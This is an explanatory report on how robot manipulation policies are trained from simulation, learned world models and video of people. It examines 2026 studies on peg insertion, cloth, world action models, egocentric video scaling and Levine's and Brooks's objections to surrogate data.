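Factory work is full of insertions, such as pins into sockets and plugs into connectors. Consider a peg 16 mm across and a hole 0.2 mm wider. If the peg goes in tilted by a small angle θ, in radians, it touches both sides of the hole at a depth of about

L = c/θ

where c is the difference between the two diameters. The two points of contact are then about L apart along the hole and d apart across it, where d is the width of the peg. If L/d is less than μ, friction can hold the peg at both points at once. The peg may then wedge, and pushing harder won't free it. Wedging becomes possible once the tilt exceeds

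θ = c/(μd)

For this peg the limit is 2.4° if μ is 0.3 and 1.8° if μ is 0.4. A policy that tilts the peg by 2° would never wedge it in a simulator that sets μ to 0.3, but could wedge it on a real part where μ is 0.4. If the hole were only 0.02 mm wider than the peg, the limit at μ = 0.3 would be about a quarter of a degree.

Errors in the simulated shape can be just as damaging. MuJoCo treats each solid as if it had no hollows, so software has to build a hole out of many small blocks. *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic ways of representing a hole. With all three at their default settings, a perfectly centred and upright peg stopped at the rim or jammed. The researchers wrote their own generator, which keeps the gap between peg and hole accurate, and used it to train policies on thousands of different parts.

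Their policy received only the positions and speeds of the arm's joints over the previous 0.6 seconds, along with its own recent actions. Without a camera or force sensor, it had to locate the hole from how contact disturbed the arm. With no training on the real robot, it inserted the peg in 173 of 237 trials (73%). The gap between peg and hole was 0.5 to 1.5 mm on each side, which is fairly loose for factory work.

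Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, used much tighter parts, with clearances as small as 0.02 mm, and gave the policy fingertip force readings. A single policy, trained entirely in simulation on a hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not practised. The robot started with the part in its gripper, and the researchers guided the arm by hand to show it the hole's approximate position.

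Tight insertion is therefore possible with simulated practice alone, at least when the parts are rigid and engineers have modelled them carefully. It gets harder when a policy must also pick up and turn the part. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a policy that picked up, turned and inserted the part succeeded in all ten trials with a 10 mm clearance, nine with 2 mm and six with 0.5 mm. Most failures in the real-world tests came during the final contact, where the fingers can hide the part from the camera and the simulated forces can be wrong.

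### Cloth, cables and liquids

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid peg. A shirt simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, three for each point. Any point may also touch any other when the cloth folds, so about 3 million pairs could come into contact. How the shirt hangs depends on its weave, its seams and how damp it is. Cables have fewer points but store energy when they bend, and a plug can spring out of the gripper. Liquids have no fixed shape, and can split into drops and merge again.

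A simulator can approximate all of these, but engineers have to choose between speed and accuracy, and reinforcement learning needs speed. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a large project on training robots in simulation, included only rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, such as doors and drawers, because its software could not simulate other kinds of objects accurately enough.

The error does not always matter. A robot that spreads a T-shirt on a table can be a centimetre or two off and still fold it acceptably. But buttoning a cuff requires the button to meet the hole, so the task needs the precision of peg insertion and also involves the physics of cloth.

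### What else a simulator needs

Even with perfect physics, a simulation would take a lot of work to build. A simulated laundry needs shirts of many shapes and weights, rooms with tables and baskets, a set of tasks to practise, and a program that checks whether each rollout succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends.

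Scoring can be difficult. Ma and colleagues found that common rewards for insertion encouraged the robot to push down before the peg was lined up. They multiplied the reward for downward progress by exp(−κd), where d is the sideways distance from the target and κ is a constant, so that pushing down earns a large reward only when the peg is nearly lined up. Someone has to find and fix a problem like this for each kind of task.

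Most of this labour is programming, so AI agents could do it. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) uses a language model to generate test scenarios in bulk and a model that can process images to score the results. It includes more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data on over 200 tasks. In *SkillWeaver* (2026), AI agents explore simulated scenes and produce demonstrations. Policies trained on these, without any real demonstrations, ran on a real arm. Automated research could therefore greatly increase coverage, which OpenAI's Rubik's cube project lacked.

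When coding agents build simulations, their mistakes can become part of the robot's training. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research in which agents set up simulations and write rewards for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. He points out that a policy trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction and sensor noise of a real arm. Agents can quickly generate many versions of the box, but they can't determine from the code how slippery the real plastic is.

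### Policies trained only in simulation

Several 2026 projects tested training in simulation on ordinary handling tasks. *MolmoB0T* generated 1.7 million demonstrations with a program that planned each grasp and movement, so no person had to operate a robot. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to objects and handle them, with 800 simulated demonstrations per task. *Demo2Skill* (2026) reconstructed scenes from first-person videos and used 500 simulated movements per task. *AffordSim* (2026) compared five kinds of policy, and the table gives the results of the best one.

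| Project | Task on the real robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up objects and placing them | 79.2% of 120 trials |
| *MolmoB0T* | Pulling a door open | 2 of 9 |
| *Zero-HLM* | Walking and handling, three tasks | 66.7% |
| *Demo2Skill* | Picking up and placing | 8 of 11 |
| *Demo2Skill* | Using two hands together | 5 of 11 |
| *Demo2Skill* | Moving an object within one hand | 6 of 11 |
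| *AffordSim* | Putting a banana on a plate | 4 of 10 |
| *AffordSim* | Pouring from a scoop into a bowl | 3 of 10 |
| *AffordSim* | Hanging a mug on a rack | 1 of 10 |

The *MolmoB0T* result is the most impressive. On the same pick-and-place tests, π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, scored 39.2% after training on more than 10,000 hours of real data. *MolmoB0T* also trained a copy of the π0 network on simulated data alone, and it did much better than the version trained on real data. The door result is less informative because hardware faults interfered with the trials.

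*Demo2Skill* is weaker evidence that robots can learn without real data, because it started from π0.5, which had already been trained on data from real robots. Eleven trials is also a small sample, so a policy that succeeds in 8 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

Simulated demonstrations seem to be about as useful as real ones on these tasks, and they are much easier to produce. With 100 demonstrations per task, *Zero-HLM* reached 43.3% using simulated data and 46.7% using real data. The advantage of simulation came from being able to make 800 demonstrations. *InstructMove* (2026) compared 200 demonstrations of each kind. The policy trained on simulated data reached the right object in 26 of 50 trials and the policy trained on real data did so in 19, but each lifted it in only 11. You would expect this if contact is the weak point, because lifting involves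 contact and reaching does not. Combining 2,000 simulated demonstrations with the 200 real ones raised the number of lifts to 18.

In *MolmoB0T*, training on more kinds of object kept improving the policy's scores in simulation, but its success on the real robot soon levelled off. The real test had only 30 trials per policy, so it could have missed a small gain. Still, an AI system running this research with only the simulated scores would have kept adding new kinds of object.

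### Copying real scenes into a simulator

In real-to-sim-to-real methods, engineers record the place where a robot will work, rebuild it in a simulator, train a policy on many variations of it and run the policy on the real robot. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues) automates the rebuilding. From one video, the software separates the objects, generates a 3D shape for each and assigns its physical properties. The last step is the least certain, because a video of a mug standing on a table does not show how heavy or slippery the mug is.

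World Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026 and published early results a week later. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how engineers check a scene rebuilt in simulation by sending the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing how the objects move. Policies trained in these scenes routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single pens and pencils out of clutter. Each of the five policies ran for an hour without human intervention.

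The cable tasks are notable because cables bend and the robot has to keep hold of them throughout. But World Labs does not give success rates or the number of attempts in each hour, and a policy could fail and try again without needing intervention. The phrase "zero real-world training data" refers only to training the policy, since the engineers recorded each real task, including demonstrations, to build the simulation.

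A copied scene can also help compare policies. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and *SimFoundry* found an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found the same ranking of five policies in both settings, but all five scored higher in simulation. A simulator can therefore help an AI system choose between policies, even if it can't predict how often the chosen one will fail on a real robot.

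Vedder wants robots to do their reinforcement learning in such copies. He argued for this in November 2026 by analogy with language models, which first imitated web text, then imitated carefully chosen examples, and became reliable only when developers trained them by trial and error. He places robot learning between the first two stages.

The analogy is a good explanation of why robots need trial and error, but weaker evidence that simulators can provide it. A language model can practice on real math problems, whereas a robot in a simulator practices on an approximation of a shirt. Paxton (2026) writes in *Ep#101* that reinforcement learning has not yet produced strong results for handling objects because the tasks are so hard to simulate accurately. Ma and colleagues' 95% result is a narrow counterexample. *MolmoB0T* does not settle the question, because its policies learned by imitating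 simulated demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

For now, combining simulated and real data works better than using either alone in some tests. *SimFoundry* trained policies to put away a marker and to put away rubbish. Those trained on both kinds of data succeeded 92% of the time on each task, compared with at most 60% for those trained on only one kind.

### Whether skilled work needs a sense of touch

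The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a more basic objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, arguing that human dexterity depends on touch, which current training methods mostly ignore. The hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers anaesthetise her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a dropped match and takes about four times as long.

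Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already worked out how to record them and which parts of the signal matter. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades finding out how far they could compress a voice and keep it intelligible. No one has done this for touch, and we have no standard way to record, send and play back what a fingertip feels. He therefore expects that companies training humanoids on video will fail, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

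Part of the hardware gap is closing. Inference Magazine mentions robot hands with 17 and 94 touch sensors. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand made by Sharpa with over 1,000 in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks counts in a human one. But better sensors do not add touch data to the millions of hours of video that companies have already collected.

The main reply is that people do much skilled work with little or no feeling in their hands. Some people with permanently numb fingers learn to guide them by sight. Some people who have lost a hand use a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that they open with a cable, to farm, weld and do construction work. Even the woman in the video lit the match. Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that folding towels and T-shirts needs neither touch sensors nor precision better than one to three centimetres.

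Factories can go further and remove the need for dexterity. An engineer can bolt a screwdriver directly to an arm, deliver parts in a fixed position, or replace a fiddly gasket with a bead of sealant. Crude grippers can then do much of the remaining work.

Brooks does not say how much touch each job requires. The fourfold slowdown in lighting matches shows that touch helps, but not whether a robot without it could make beds or stock shelves. The replies also have a gap. The woman with numb fingertips could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and a hook user feels the cable pull at the shoulder. Both also have a human brain to compensate for the missing touch, which a robot policy does not. Redesigning the workplace helps less in homes and repair work, where the robot has to deal with whatever is there. Even in factories, people still assemble most wiring harnesses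 by hand because the cables are floppy and the designs vary.

Simulation gets around part of Brooks's objection. He mainly objects to learning from video, which contains no forces, whereas a simulator calculates a force at every contact. Ma and colleagues' policy learned to use fingertip force without any recordings of human touch, and Bronars and colleagues' policy found holes with no touch sensors at all. Both policies handled rigid parts. For a soft fingertip sliding over cloth, engineers would need touch recordings to check whether the simulated forces were right, and Brooks says no one knows how to make such recordings.

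## Learned world models as a source of robot experience

A network can learn how cloth moves from recordings, so engineers don't have to write equations for it. Such a network is called a world model. *Action Images* (2026) gives the usual definition in robotics, a model that takes actions and the current state as input and predicts future states. In symbols, it estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

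where the o's are observations, such as camera images, and aₜ is the action at moment t. Given a few images of a shirt and a command to raise the left gripper by 5 cm, the model produces an image in which the sleeve has risen. A program can feed that image back in with another action and get a whole rollout without a robot.

A hand-built simulator needs the shape, mass and friction of every object, while a world model needs only recordings of images and actions. But what the world model learns about friction is spread over millions of parameters, so an engineer who measures the real value can't enter it directly. Ordinary video generators take a picture and a written request but no actions, so they may produce a convincing video of a shirt being folded but can't show what would happen if the gripper closed two centimetres too far to the left. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied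 Manipulation* (2026), the benefit of practising in a learned simulator depends on whether the simulator preserves the causal effects of the robot's actions.

### Planning by predicted outcomes

A robot can use a world model to try out actions before it moves. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained such a model in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, without action labels, to fill in hidden parts of each clip. The network predicted an internal summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings, including failed attempts, to predict the next summary from the current one and the gripper's movement.

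To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_goal‖₁

where z summarises the current image, z_goal summarises the goal picture, and P is the summary the model predicts after those actions. In the tests T was 1. The program sampled 800 possible actions, kept the best, sampled again near them, and did this ten times. The robot then carried out the chosen action, took a new image and planned again.

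The researchers ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%. For these tasks, the system also received pictures of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so a person had done part of the planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, which is acceptable for moving a cup on a table but far too slow for catching a hem as it slips.

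### Practice inside the model

A world model can also replace the robot during reinforcement learning. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, tried this on three hard two-armed tasks. Their policy proposes a block of 50 commands, which takes about 1.7 seconds to carry out. The world model predicts the camera images that would follow, and a second network, the value model, scores each image for progress towards finishing the task. The block's score, called its advantage, is

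A = (average V over the predicted images) − V(current image)

where V is the value model's output. A block that ends with a brick above the wrong bin gets a negative score. The policy trains on good and bad blocks together with their scores, and on the real robot the program asks it for actions with the highest score.

| Task | Recorded attempts | π0.5, imitation only | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
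| Sorting bricks from a moving conveyor | 3,673 | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing and zipping a backpack | 2,985 | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Packing a cup in a box and closing it | 3,350 | 35% | 60% | 95% |

RECAP is a reinforcement learning method that reuses recorded attempts without practising in a world model. It is the fairest comparison because it started from the same policy as RISE and used the same task recordings. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RISE made the robot much more reliable, but it still needed thousands of real attempts at each task, most of them human demonstrations.

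Other researchers use a world model to make new demonstrations for imitation learning. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) describes the 3D World Simulator, which represents a scene as a cloud of points in space and predicts touch-sensor readings as well as images. For each task, the researchers trained the simulator on about 200 teleoperated episodes, or two hours of data. They collected 100 demonstrations inside the simulator and another 100 on the real robot, and trained four kinds of policy on each set.

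Policies trained on the two sets had similar average success on the real robot at fitting a plug into a socket, folding a cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. In the plug task, policies trained with simulated touch also did much better than policies trained on real images without touch. These results are impressive because cloth and close-fitting parts are hard to simulate by hand. But building the model took about 200 real episodes, twice the number of real demonstrations it matched, so this comparison doesn't show that the model reduces the need for robot data. It would do so only if it could produce thousands of useful demonstrations, or demonstrations of situations missing from the original 200 episodes.

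The recording time per task is at least modest. For an earlier model of this type, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports about 600 episodes of unscripted play per task, which one person could record in around six hours. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take 6,000 hours, less than the 10,000 hours of recordings used to train *π0*. However, the researchers restricted how the robot could move in some tasks, such as block pushing, where the grippers could only slide across the table.

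### Predicting video and action together

A world action model predicts what the robot will see and what it should do in a single step. It estimates the probability of future images o⁺ and actions a, given past images o⁻ and a written instruction c:

p(o⁺, a | o⁻, c) = p(o⁺ | o⁻, c) × p(a | o⁻, o⁺)

The first factor predicts video, such as how the table will look as the shirt is folded. The second, called inverse dynamics, gives the movements that would turn the present scene into the predicted one. The combination isn't quite a world model by the definition at the start, because the action is an output. It produces a plan without searching through hundreds of candidates, but it does not predict what a different action would have caused.

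In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA turned a video generator with 14 billion parameters into a robot policy called DreamZero. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, and trained two leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same recordings. They then tested every policy in new places with new objects. On tasks like those in the training data, DreamZero made 62.2% of the possible progress, compared with 27.4% for the better VLA. On ten tasks absent from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it made 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

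Progress scores give credit for partly finished tasks, so they make robots look more competent than they are. In a similar test on a different robot arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of them. It also performs poorly on tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. In most failures, the model generated a wrong video and the robot then followed it closely.

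Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), at the robotics company Robotera and Tsinghua University, worked on that weakness in *Video Prediction Policy 2*. They found that existing world action models often predict the wrong movement in unfamiliar scenes. They started with a general video generator that followed the instruction in only 4% of robot test scenes, as judged by a GPT model. Further training on a large collection of manipulation videos with detailed captions raised this to 90%. The captions specify which hand or gripper moves, which object it handles and how, so the instructions are less ambiguous.

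The finished policy, VPP2, succeeded in 58.5% of attempts across ten kinds of task on real ALOHA arms, a common two-armed research robot, without training on those tasks. π0.5 reached 40.0% and another world action model, Fast-WAM, reached 20.5% after training on the same ALOHA recordings. VPP2's training data included this type of robot, so only the tasks were new. Its success rate is still well below what commercial work such as laundry would require.

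### Whether a world model adds information

The main objection to learned world models is that they can't contain physics that is absent from their training data. Information theory makes this precise. Let W be some fact about the world, such as how slippery damp glass is, D the recordings used to train the model, and X the rollouts it generates. If X depends on W only through D, then

I(W; X) ≤ I(W; D)

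where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A million hours of generated rollouts therefore reveal no more about damp glass than the recordings did. If every jar in the recordings was dry, the model will probably show a damp jar staying safely in the gripper, and more computing won't correct it.

The inequality is correct, but it limits information, not skill. The rules of chess fit on a page, but AlphaZero needed a great deal of practice to turn them into good play. Robot recordings also contain information that imitation learning wastes. A recording of a dropped jar is a bad example to copy, but a world model can learn from it what happens when the fingers press too lightly. The policy can then learn to press harder by practicing inside the model.

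RISE's lead over RECAP looks like this kind of gain, since both used the same task recordings. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because Yang and colleagues had also pretrained their world model on two large datasets from other robots. In a separate series of brick-sorting tests, the full method succeeded 70% of the time. Without the pretraining it succeeded 15% of the time, less than the 35% the policy reached without practicing in the world model. Those two lower figures are 3 and 7 successes in 20 trials, so the difference could be chance. Still, the drop from 70% shows how much RISE depended on data from outside the task.

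Broad video, the other outside source, can supply information that a small robot dataset lacks, such as how drawers open and how cloth hangs. Ye and colleagues tested its value with smaller training runs of DreamZero and VLAs on the same diverse robot recordings. DreamZero made 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, while VLAs of similar size made none and often hovered near the object without touching it. Because the robot data were identical, the advantage must come from the video pretraining, the training goal of predicting video, or both.

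A more direct test added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks missing from the robot data. The video contained no motor commands, yet DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Video without motor commands is harder to use in a model that takes actions as input. *DreamDojo* (2026) addresses this by attaching a "latent action" to each video, a set of numbers that stands in for the missing command. After pretraining on egocentric video, it replaces the part of the network that receives these numbers and trains it on recordings from the target robot. The robot data are then needed mainly to link the robot's commands to movements the model has already learned from video of people.

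Training on more video does not guarantee a model that is useful for control. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, after training it further on the same robot dataset. It failed every pick-and-place trial. Cosmos was so slow that it could consider only a tenth as many candidate actions as their own model, and it still took four minutes to choose each action. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the quality of its predictions, but at that speed a robot would need over an hour to move a cup, which is too slow to be useful even if the predictions are good.

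More video would not supply the missing data on force either. The 3D World Simulator can predict touch because its training data came from grippers with touch sensors on their fingertips. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes a larger model trained on touch-rich demonstrations of 450 tasks with six types of robot. People had to make those recordings with real sensors on real objects. Learned world models therefore ease the shortage of visual data much more than the shortage of touch data.

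### How errors accumulate

When a world model uses its own predictions as input, a mistake in one image carries over into the next. If each predicted step is valid with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, all H steps of a rollout are valid with probability p^H. For p = 0.99 and H = 100, that is about 0.37.

| Chance that each step is valid | Valid after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 600 steps |
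|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The last column shows the one-minute shirt fold at ten steps a second, or 600 steps. A model that is right on 99% of steps would almost never get through it without a mistake. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice a distorted sleeve makes the next prediction harder. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misplaced shadow. The harmful ones matter most in reinforcement learning, which can exploit them just as it exploits the errors of a hand-built simulator.

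The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. RISE starts each one from a real recorded moment and predicts at most two blocks of commands, or about 3.3 seconds. It can stop there because its value model estimates progress before the task ends. RISE also mixes recorded data into the training. The policy succeeded in 5% of its trials when 10% of the training data was recorded, 50% when 60% was, and 30% when 90% was.

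Another remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes. In ordinary training the model always receives the true previous images, so it never learns to recover from a bad one. During training, V-JEPA 2 predicted two steps in a row. Training for the 3D World Simulator gradually lengthened the chain of predictions and added random noise to the past observations. Over rollouts of 200 frames, the simulator's predictions of images, depth, shape and touch were more accurate on average than those of the six earlier models it was compared with.

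A working robot can also replace predictions with real observations. V-JEPA 2 takes a new image after every action, and DreamZero swaps its predicted images for real ones after each 1.6-second block. This stops errors from building up, but it isn't possible during practice inside the model because there are no real images to swap in.

Automated research could probably speed up work on world models, because much of it needs no robot. A program can hide the end of a recording, have the model predict it and measure the error, so AI agents could compare thousands of designs on existing data. The work does need a lot of computing. Pretraining RISE's world model took 16 high-end AI chips about a week, and adapting it to each task took eight of them three more days. But a recording shows only the result of the action someone took. A policy that practises inside the model will try grips and pushes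 that no one recorded, and researchers can only find out whether the model predicts those correctly by trying some of them on a real robot.

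## Pretraining on video of people at work

People make far more grips and pushes in a day than robots have ever tried, and a head-worn camera can record these movements without a robot. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of egocentric video for pretraining, covering 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects in homes, shops, factories and schools. People also work at full speed. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that teleoperators often move robot hands slowly to keep control and protect the hardware, and that a policy trained on their demonstrations is slow too.

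But video of people lacks motor commands and forces, and it shows a body that differs from the robot's. A two-fingered gripper, for example, has no movement equivalent to a person rolling a pen between finger and thumb.

### From a hand on video to a robot command

The most direct remedy is to track the hands. For *EgoDex* (2025), people wore a headset that records the 3D position of their hands along with the video, which produced 829 hours of tabletop work. For most other video, software has to estimate the positions afterwards. Zheng and colleagues' software works out how the camera moved, then locates 21 points on each hand. It describes arm movement as the change in the wrist's position and orientation since the start of a short block of actions:

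ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

Here W₀ and Wₜ are the wrist's position and orientation in the room at the start and at moment t, so movements of the person's head cancel out. Another program finds the joint angles that bring a robot hand closest to the 21 points without bending any joint too far. The result has much the same form as a teleoperated demonstration, so a policy can train on it in the same way. When pretraining used only wrist movement and left out the fingers, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

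Hand tracking is still imprecise. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that their software misplaced each point by 29 mm on average, or 8 mm after correcting for the overall position, orientation and size of the hand. That is accurate enough for clearing a table but not for fitting a peg into a tight hole. They did not estimate how far the hand was open, so their policy had to learn from robot recordings when to close the gripper.

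Another approach infers an action from each pair of images, without tracking anything. One network, E, compresses the change between two images into a few numbers, z. A second network, F, has to reconstruct the later image from the earlier one and z:

zₜ = E(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) and ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ, zₜ)

Because z is so small, training pushes it to encode what changed, which is often the movement of the hand but can also be a passing shadow. DreamDojo uses latent actions of this kind. *ZimaBlue* (2026), from Joy Future Academy, uses no actions at this stage. Its world action model first learns from video to predict images, then learns from robot recordings which commands produce the predicted changes.

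Joint training uses human and robot recordings in the same training run. Kareer and colleagues treated people as one more type of robot and used equal parts human and robot data.

### How performance grows with hours of video

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video and measured how well each predicted hand movements in videos it had not trained on. The error, L, followed

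L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

The fit is very close, but it has only five points, and a power law with an exponent of about 0.16 would stay within 3% of the same line. The straight line also has to bend eventually, because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, well short of the 10 million that Dyna Robotics is aiming for. On a logarithmic curve, each equal improvement requires doubling the total hours, so each additional hour helps less, although Zheng and colleagues report no evidence of diminishing returns.

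The robot's performance improved along with the predictions. The researchers trained each model further on teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or roughly 0.1 per doubling of video. The researchers trained every model twice and tested each version about ten times per task.

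The final policy's average success rate was 54% higher than that of a policy without pretraining, though it is unclear whether this is a relative gain or 54 percentage points. The final policy also went through an extra training stage, which used 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tasks, made with matching cameras. After that stage, the model was given one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of shirt folding, and it scored 0.88 on the task. Models that skipped either the video pretraining or the extra stage failed. The extra stage's data included other kinds of folding, but not shirt folding.

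*ZimaBlue* used six times as much video. The researchers tested four versions of its policy on 12 tasks, with ten trials of each. All four versions had the same final training on DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, but none was trained on demonstrations of the test tasks.

| Pretraining data | Eight tasks in ordinary conditions | Four with new lighting or backgrounds | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
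| No robotics data before DROID | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of robot recordings | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

On the same tests, π0.5 succeeded 54.4% of the time. The first ten percentage points of the rise from 36.1% to 77.8% came from robot recordings, although the summary of *ZimaBlue* attributes the whole rise to video. The video also included some footage of robots and simulations. Doubling the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours helped mainly in unfamiliar surroundings, where the policy succeeded in 23 of 40 trials instead of 14, a useful gain but on a small sample.

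### Policies trained on minutes of video

At the other extreme, *HumanEgo* (Wang, He et al., 2026) trained policies on half an hour of video per task, with no robot data and no large-scale pretraining of the policy. A person wearing camera glasses performed the task. Software then replaced the person's arm in the video with a gripper and calculated each hand's position relative to each object. A gripper can approach a cup from the same direction as a hand, so the policy could run on the robot without further training.

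The policy trained on video succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four tasks, with 40 trials per task: serving bread, unstacking cups, watering flowers with two arms and turning a crank. A standard imitation method called ACT, trained on half an hour of teleoperation per task, succeeded in 51.2%. Part of this difference came from the learning method, but when the researchers trained their own policy on teleoperated data for the bread task, it succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 95% when trained on video.

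Human demonstrations took about 40 seconds each and teleoperated ones about 60, so half an hour produced roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The human demonstrations were also smoother and more varied.

Wang and colleagues also reimplemented five earlier methods that learn from human video, including EgoZero, which uses smart glasses and represents the scene as a set of points. With the same half hour of data, the five averaged between 1.9% and 45.0%, and the point-based methods did worst. A rival's method may perform below its best when researchers rebuild it, but the spread shows how much the results depend on how software converts the video.

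The conversion in *HumanEgo* assumes that an object stays fixed in the hand once grasped, so it doesn't cover objects that slip or are turned with the fingers. It also treats the grip as either open or closed. Precision levels off at about a centimetre, and success drops sharply without the glasses' special hand tracking.

Simulation can replace some of these shortcuts. *EgoEngine* (2026) rebuilds human videos in a simulator to produce matching robot images and actions. Policies trained on this data controlled a real humanoid with dexterous hands, again without robot demonstrations. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) starts from a single video with depth measurements and refines the movement in simulation, because copying human hand motion directly is unreliable.

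### When video of people starts to help

Kareer and colleagues studied why some policies learn from human video and others do not. They trained π0.5 on 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of four tasks, mixed with robot recordings of the most similar task. For each task, the video showed something missing from the robot data. For example, robots had packed eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour.

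Adding the video raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar bedroom from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table of new objects rose from 53% to 63%, and accuracy in sorting eggs from 57% to 78%. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 trials.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with models whose robot pretraining ranged from none to the full variety of tasks and places. With none or a quarter of that variety, human video did not help. On the dresser task, it did not help even with half the variety, and may have done some harm. The gains became substantial at three quarters and grew when pretraining included other types of robot. This threshold applies to simple joint training without a special conversion step. *HumanEgo* avoided it by building the correspondence between hand and gripper into the software.

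Kareer and colleagues also counted mistakes by type, and human video seems to have improved the policies' choice of actions more reliably than their physical skill. On three of the four tasks, it greatly reduced reasoning errors, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Fumbled grasps and placements became much rarer only in egg sorting. On the dresser task they rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because the policy now got far enough to reach the steps where it could fumble.

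### Levine's objection to surrogate data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and one of Kareer's co-authors, had argued in *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that surrogate data cannot replace data from real robots. A spork is part spoon and part fork and does neither job well. His argument has four premises:

1. Simulation, video of people and recordings from hand-held grippers all differ from what a robot experiences.
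2. To use them, engineers have to design a correspondence between the surrogate and the robot.
3. A policy can learn only behaviour that falls in the overlap: it has to appear in the surrogate data, survive the conversion and work on the robot.
4. More capable models get better at telling surrogate data from real data, so the overlap shrinks. Hiding the difference weakens the model by removing information that it could use.

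He concludes that surrogate data is a useful supplement to robot data but no substitute for it.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. A policy trained by imitation learns p(a | o), the probability of each action given the observations. If the images show whether a hand belongs to a person or a robot, the network can learn separate responses for each, and it can score well in training even if the two sets of responses have nothing in common.

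Kareer and colleagues' results are the best evidence against this premise as a general rule. With little pretraining, the model's internal representations of people and robots did form separate clusters. As pretraining became more varied, the clusters overlapped more and transfer improved. But the researchers varied only the data, not the model's size, so they did not test whether a larger model would separate the two again. The result also supports Levine's conclusion, because the pretraining that made human video useful consisted of robot recordings.

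*HumanEgo* is a counterexample to the claim that hiding the difference between human and robot must weaken a policy. Painting out the arm removed information, yet the policy outperformed the same network trained on robot data. But as the third premise predicts, the policy cannot learn a person's grip force or finger movements, because they are lost in the conversion.

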